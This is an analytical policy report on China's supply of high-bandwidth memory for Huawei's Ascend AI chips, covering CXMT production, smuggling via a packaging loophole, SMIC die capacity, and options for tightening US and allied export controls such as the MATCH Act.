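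People familiar with the industry told Reuters that Chinese chip designers can't get enough advanced memory to raise their output, and that HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September as memory costs rose, according to Popa.

A high price would also mean that less memory was smuggled than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI takes the unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply China and divides it by a price of $15 per gigabyte. The broker's price is about $111 per gigabyte for a 36-gigabyte stack. If the distributors charged a similar price, the same revenue would represent about a seventh as much memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

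### Huawei's own memory

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 with memory under its own brand, and Downing notes that it doesn't name the manufacturer. Some of this memory may not be HBM. Epoch AI cites a purported photograph of the 950PR in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch suspects that CXMT supplies the modules, either as LPDDR or as a custom design.

Huawei may also be trying to make memory itself. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes claims that Huawei is building memory factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen. Huawei denies the claims. Supply estimates should not add Huawei-branded memory to CXMT's output unless its manufacturer is named, because they could count some of the same memory twice.

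### Substitutes for HBM

#### Ordinary memory

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, so they do arithmetic equally fast. The 950PR's memory transfers 1,600 gigabytes per second and the 950DT's transfers 4,000. At those speeds, a 950PR running a 70-gigabyte model could generate at most 23 tokens a second for a single user, and a 950DT could generate at most 57.

The difference matters much less for reading prompts, so an operator can use 950PRs to read prompts and 950DTs to write answers, which saves scarce HBM for the work where it helps most. This works well for serving finished models, but the 950PR still can't fully replace the 950DT because so much AI work now consists of generating tokens. That includes much of modern training, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

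CXMT also gets over three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory as from a wafer of high-bandwidth memory, so the same factory can supply memory for many more 950PRs than 950DTs.

#### Older HBM

A designer can make up for slow stacks by using more of them. The 910C gets 3,200 gigabytes per second from eight stacks of HBM2E, not far below what the 950DT gets from four newer ones. But this takes twice as many stacks per chip, and Huawei's HBM2E came mainly from the stockpile. The old stacks don't meet the 950DT's requirement of at least 24 gigabytes per stack, since most of them hold 16.

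CXMT's HBM3E may not fully meet the 950DT's requirements either. If each stack ran only at the standard HBM3 speed of 819 gigabytes per second, four stacks would provide about 3,300 gigabytes per second, less than the 4,000 that Huawei advertises.

#### Custom stacked memory

Huawei plans to present an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More connections would let a manufacturer reach high bandwidth with slower memory dies. A stack with 2,048 connections, running at HBM3's speed of 6.4 gigabits per second per connection, would provide 1,638 gigabytes per second, a third more than the fastest HBM3E.

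This could help CXMT, which has trouble making fast memory. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to close the bandwidth gap with a custom design. But the manufacturer would still have to stack and bond the dies, and CXMT loses many dies at that stage. Denser connections are also harder to align. The work is still at the research stage, and Huawei and CXMT will both present papers at a chip design conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*.

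### Whether SMIC's dies are the real limit

More memory won't help Huawei if SMIC can't make enough processor dies. The best evidence for this possible shortage comes from IFP, which reports that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart as of October 2025 contained TSMC dies, so China might not yet have been making its own in volume.

The Ascend 950 makes that less likely. Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC for this new design. Each of its two dies covers about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for the 910C's, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If 12.5 per cent of the larger dies work and defects are spread evenly, about 29 per cent of the smaller ones should work. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get 41 usable dies from each wafer, compared with 10 of the larger ones.

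Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates would take about 2.7 million dies, including assembly losses. SMIC could make them with 9 per cent of its 2026 capacity, or 16 per cent if only 5 per cent of the large dies worked. Phone makers and other AI chip designers compete for the rest of that capacity, but die supply doesn't seem to be the tightest limit on production of chips with HBM. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for better lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which also suggests that dies aren't the tightest limit.

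However, the 950PR needs no HBM. If SMIC had dies to spare and CXMT had enough ordinary memory, Huawei could build far more than 750,000 of these chips. Either customers don't want more chips with slow memory, or dies are scarcer than the capacity figures suggest. If dies are scarce, four more HBM stacks would let Huawei build a 950DT instead of a 950PR, but wouldn't increase its number of chips or total TPP. The HBM ban would then mainly reduce the quality of Chinese chips.

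If the memory shortage ended, SMIC's die production would fairly quickly become the limit on Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, which would take 10 million dies. To make that many, SMIC would have to use all 60,000 of its monthly wafers at a yield of 17 per cent, or a third of them at 52 per cent. With a third of its wafers and the 12.5 per cent yield that IFP uses, it could make enough dies for about 1.2 million chips. Lifting the HBM ban would therefore increase Huawei's output a great deal, but probably not fivefold.

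### The memory inside imported chips

An imported AI chip comes with its own HBM and doesn't depend on SMIC, CXMT or a Chinese packaging plant. The estimate of 5.3 million stacks for the chips BIS had approved by May 2026 assumes that all of them were H200s, which have six stacks each. If about 30,000 were AMD's MI325X, which has eight, the total would rise by only about 1%. That number of MI325Xs is in line with the January estimates of the export cap.

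Far fewer have reached users in mainland China. The next table converts several quantities reported during 2026 into memory stacks, at six per H200.

| Chips | Number | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| H200s and MI325Xs approved by May | 880,000 | 5.3 million |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 3.6 million |
| H200s that Beijing reportedly might admit for training | up to 200,000 | up to 1.2 million |
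| H200s implied by Nvidia's reported sales to China in one quarter | 80,000 | 480,000 |

Chinese factories made at most about 1.5 million HBM stacks in 2026. The approved chips would therefore supply at least three and a half times as much HBM, and the chips in Hong Kong more than twice as much.

These imported stacks also support more computing power, since an H200 has a TPP of about 2,640 per stack, a third more than the 950DT. Buyers would have little reason to strip H200s for their memory, because an H200's six stacks would fetch $24,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price, while Chinese dealers were asking the equivalent of about $100,000 per H200 for complete servers.

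## Options for tightening the memory controls

Huawei has probably used up the South Korean memory it stockpiled before the ban, so tighter controls can reduce only its other two sources of HBM, smuggling and Chinese production. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that Huawei got three times as many stacks from Chinese factories as from smugglers. None of the four options below would directly affect the half of Huawei's chips that use slower memory.

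| Option | Source it would cut | How soon | Who must cooperate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the packaging gap | Smuggled stacks | Weeks | Packaging firms and customs officers in Asia | Licences for some ordinary chips |
| Make HBM sellers check buyers | Smuggled stacks | Months | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and their distributors | Paperwork |
| Control more tools and their servicing | Chinese-made stacks | A year or more | The Netherlands and Japan | Lost sales for toolmakers, Chinese retaliation |
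| Restrict CXMT by name | Chinese-made stacks | Months to years | The same two countries | Dearer memory worldwide |

### Closing the packaging gap

BIS judges memory packaged with a processor only by the processor's performance. Smugglers reportedly exploit this by attaching Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for data centre use, exporting the package without a licence and recovering the memory in China. Many of the memory stacks break in the process. Stan's summary of The Information's report also quotes TechRadar's criticism that the report contains no shipment volumes, seizures or company names.

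Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* raises the question of whether this is smuggling if it is "technically legal". It probably is, since US export rules forbid any transaction intended to evade them. But prosecutors would have to prove that intent, and a customs officer who opens the box sees a chip that needs no licence. A better rule would let the officer stop the shipment because of the memory in it.

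It is hard to tighten the memory controls without catching ordinary products. Some large network routers use chips with HBM but do little AI arithmetic, and the same is true of some reprogrammable chips for telecoms and test equipment. A BIS limit on the ratio of memory bandwidth to TPP would do a poor job of separating these products from AI chips such as the H20. The H20 has about 1.7 gigabytes per second for each point of TPP, while AMD's Alveo U280, a reprogrammable card, has more than 2, so a limit of 2 would catch the Alveo and miss the H20.

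A flat limit on the package's total memory bandwidth would be better. A limit of 1,000 gigabytes per second would cover even a single HBM3E stack at full speed and exclude most of the reprogrammable chips, which use older memory. It would also miss a single HBM3 stack, which has a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second.

The most thorough wording would require a licence for any package containing HBM newer than HBM2, but exempt products with an established market outside China. Processors made only to carry memory across a border wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because they have no other customers. BIS used a similar test in its H200 policy. Makers of new router chips would need licences for China until they built up sales elsewhere. The rule would also cover weak chips with a lot of memory, like the H20, which BIS had to restrict by letter.

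BIS could issue such a rule in a day, though it would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, where packaging firms reportedly do this work. The immediate gain would be small. On Epoch AI's estimates, smuggled memory supports about 5 per cent of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 chips, and nobody knows how much of that memory came this way. The gap could matter more in 2027, when Huawei's stockpile will be gone and it plans to use mostly Korean memory in the Ascend 960DT.

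### Making sellers check their buyers

When Samsung sells HBM to a company in Singapore, it needs a US licence only if it knows that a Chinese company will receive the memory. BIS could reverse the burden of proof, as it has for advanced processors, which factories must presume are controlled AI chips if the designer is unapproved. BIS tightened this presumption in November 2026, but only for logic chips.

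BIS could require HBM sellers to presume that the memory is going to a Chinese company unless the buyer is an approved chip designer, or an approved packaging firm confirms in writing whose chips it has put the memory in. BIS already requires something similar under its licence exception for older HBM, so this would mainly extend the same paperwork to newer memory.

HBM suits this kind of check unusually well because it has only three main makers and a few large buyers, and during a shortage the makers can turn away a questionable customer without losing sales.

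However, BIS would need to count stacks buyer by buyer. Epoch AI's figures imply that the HBM smugglers supplied to Huawei equals about 0.45 per cent of what Nvidia has in 2026. The existing licence exception allows discrepancies of up to 1 per cent. If BIS applied the same tolerance to the whole market, it could miss all of the smuggled memory. A small buyer that can't account for most of its stacks would be much easier to spot.

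Distributors are the obvious place to start, because Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors. BIS could require distributors to report their final customers, or require HBM makers to sell directly to customers.

Front companies would still be a problem. In a press release from Senator Kim's office, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts calls the current equipment controls a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing gets around through such firms. But checking ownership papers would be useful even if it missed some of them, because smugglers would have to keep creating companies with a plausible business and getting each one past sellers who don't need the sale.

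### Controlling the tools for making HBM

Even perfect enforcement against smuggling would not slow China's own production. To do that, the United States would have to restrict more of the machines that Chinese factories import.

Lithography machines print the circuits on memory dies. CXMT can't buy the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, so it relies on deep-ultraviolet machines, according to *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (2026). The best of these are immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them and may still sell some models to China. Other machines etch the through-silicon vias, fill them with metal, inspect the dies and bond them into stacks.

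#### Which tools matter most

CXMT already has far more memory wafers than it uses for HBM, so a ban on new lithography machines would have little effect on its HBM output for the next year or two. Tools for making the vias are a more direct target because CXMT needs them to convert ordinary production lines to HBM.

CXMT's yields suggest that inspection tools are also worth controlling. On SemiAnalysis's estimates, perfect bonding would raise CXMT's HBM yield from about 25 per cent to only 35 per cent, because most of its dies are faulty before assembly. If better etching and inspection doubled the share of good dies, the yield would rise to 49 per cent without any improvement in bonding.

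China already makes some of these tools well, which would weaken tighter controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced production requires, though they may be slower and Chinese firms couldn't replace every Japanese machine quickly. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines. The choice is therefore between a narrow control on HBM tools, which China can partly replace, and a broad control on lithography machines, which it can't. The lithography control would affect all of China's memory production.

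#### Servicing

A ban on repairs could work faster than a ban on sales. The United States already bars its own toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so. Both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year without this help.

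ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would stop the factories. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and hired locally, and they could take better-paid jobs with the factories if their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in ASML's machines, for example, wear out and usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements. A ban would therefore probably cause more breakdowns and lower output, and the damage would depend heavily on whether it also covered parts.

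### The MATCH Act

The main proposal for both kinds of control is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. House sponsors introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim lead the Senate version.

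The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the April text, would work as follows:

- Every immersion lithography machine, and every tool for etching or filling through-silicon vias, would need a licence for China, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Officials would have to refuse the licences.
- Officials would review which other tools China can't make in volume at world-class quality, and control those too. The text doesn't name bonding machines, but officials could add them.
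- CXMT, Huawei, SMIC and certain other Chinese companies would lose access to practically all American and allied equipment, parts and servicing. So would contractors that manufacture at their direction, such as a packaging firm that stacks dies for CXMT.
- Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own to their companies.

The April bill covers foreign machines that contain any controlled American content. It also covers those with chips presumably made using American technology, a category that includes almost every modern machine.

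Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If Trump signed the April version at the end of December 2026, allied companies could keep selling until late May 2027, or late August with the extension. Chinese factories would have a strong incentive to stockpile machines and parts in the meantime, as chip companies did with HBM in December 2024. The bill would expire after five years.

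The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes a softer version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire told them that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. Earlier the same day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year.

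#### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far" and that he will ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passes, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. He planned to hold talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also says allies should agree on export restrictions together.

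Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The bill could also affect Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon in Japan. But the Netherlands has given way before. Although it criticised American restrictions in 2023, it introduced its own later that year and has tightened them several times since.

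The bill's sponsors argue that the current arrangement punishes American companies for obeying rules their competitors don't face. ChinaTalk says servicing in China can provide as much as a quarter of an allied toolmaker's income. The sponsors' complaint is fair, though it could equally justify loosening the American rules.

ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with Ronald Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from helping build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time because Washington has been negotiating for years and the bill threatens particular companies' profits more than it threatens national security. Much depends on enforcement, because an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could interpret the law narrowly. ChinaTalk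 expects such an administration to do little beyond the minimum.

#### South Korea

South Korea matters most for the first two options because its companies make most of the world's HBM. It has better reasons to cooperate than the Netherlands does. Samsung and SK Hynix already have more orders than they can fill, and CXMT is a growing competitor. South Korean prosecutors have accused several former Samsung employees of leaking Samsung's secrets to CXMT. Samsung and SK Hynix also own memory factories in China that depend on imported machines, but the April MATCH Act exempts existing factories whose owners are headquartered outside China and the other countries of concern.

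### Restricting CXMT by name

The Pentagon lists CXMT as a Chinese military company under Section 1260H, but CXMT is not on the American blacklist that matters most for exports. The Pentagon listing hurts its reputation and its chances of selling to the Pentagon's suppliers, but doesn't stop anyone from selling it machines. From December 2027, a separate law will bar US government agencies from buying products that contain CXMT's chips.

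BIS has not put CXMT on the Entity List. Huawei has been on it since 2019, so American companies need a licence to send Huawei almost anything. The main restrictions on CXMT depend on what each factory makes. Factories that produce advanced memory can't get American equipment without a licence, but CXMT can still buy much of what it needs for less advanced production.

#### Why BIS has treated it differently

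CXMT broke ground on its first factory in 2017, shortly before US restrictions ruined another Chinese memory company, Fujian Jinhua. The Taiwanese think tank DSET says CXMT learned from Jinhua to "carefully navigate around US red lines". Huawei, by contrast, was facing US criminal charges of breaking sanctions on Iran when BIS added it to the Entity List. CXMT has also made itself less vulnerable to US restrictions by buying more from Chinese suppliers.

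The other likely reasons are commercial and diplomatic. CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory for phones and computers, it buys a lot of foreign equipment, and adding it to the list would have strained the trade truce with China. These reasons have weakened since CXMT began limited production of HBM3E, as EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* reported on 7 December.

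CXMT sued the Pentagon in August to get off its blacklist. The company argues that its products follow standard civilian specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) quotes Mark Shi, a Shanghai lawyer, who says recent cases involving Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec show that American judges are willing to examine the Pentagon's evidence. Even if CXMT wins, BIS could still restrict it under a different law, which leaves courts much less room to intervene.

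#### What a listing would do

The Jinhua case shows how quickly a listing can work against a new factory. American engineers left within days in 2018, and production soon stopped. CXMT is much harder to stop because it is now the world's fourth-largest memory maker, with machines already running and a network of Chinese suppliers.

An ordinary Entity List entry would also mainly restrict American suppliers. Current rules exempt chipmaking machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, so CXMT could replace some American tools with Japanese ones. Listing CXMT would therefore accomplish much more if the allies imposed similar controls, which the MATCH Act is meant to bring about. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the April bill would restrict five Chinese chip companies by law, so BIS could no longer choose to leave CXMT unrestricted.

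In November, the Republican senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on CXMT in the American market (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). The ban wouldn't reduce the amount of HBM CXMT can make for Huawei. It could even give CXMT more reason to make HBM by reducing demand for its ordinary memory.

### Objections and replies

#### Faster Chinese substitution

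Each restriction on foreign tools guarantees customers for Chinese toolmakers, and can also push Chinese companies towards designs that don't need the restricted tools. Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, reports that CXMT is turning to custom three-dimensional memory because it can't get the equipment for HBM.

Advocates of controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign tools as fast as it could, so new restrictions add little to its motivation. This argument is convincing for lithography, where Chinese companies are still far behind despite years of effort and money, but less so for etching and deposition. Chinese factories often buy better Japanese machines for those steps when they can, and a ban would send those orders to Chinese companies whose machines are nearly good enough.

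The objection hardly applies to closing the packaging gap or checking buyers, because both measures would enforce a ban that China has been trying to overcome since 2024.

#### Retaliation

China has already pushed Washington to suspend one expansion of export controls. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced new controls on rare earths, including those used to make advanced memory chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The MATCH Act could provoke a similar response. The current truce expires on 10 January 2027.

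ChinaTalk suggests that a law might provoke less retaliation than a BIS rule, because the president could tell Beijing that Congress had left him no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads trade talks with China, said of another law, "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill." ChinaTalk gives a poor example of this approach limiting the damage. After Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms through the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States within weeks. ChinaTalk concedes that Beijing may restrict rare earths whether Congress or the president is responsible.

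Closing the packaging gap should be less provocative because it takes away nothing that China could buy openly. But China threatened countermeasures over the November rule on renting chips, which American officials also presented as closing a loophole.

#### The memory shortage

Damaging CXMT, the fourth-largest memory producer, looks unwise because memory is scarce and expensive everywhere. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) describes surging prices for DRAM, the ordinary memory that CXMT mostly makes. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Apple has considered buying from CXMT, which hopes to use the shortage to grow abroad. If a loss of parts and servicing reduced CXMT's output, its Chinese customers would have to compete for Korean and American memory, raising prices for everyone.

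This is a good argument against restricting everything CXMT buys, as the April MATCH Act would, but not against controls aimed at HBM. If CXMT couldn't get the tools to convert more production lines to HBM, it would probably keep using those lines for ordinary memory, which yields far more bits per wafer, and this would ease the shortage. The drawback is that some of the extra memory could go into Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which doesn't need HBM.
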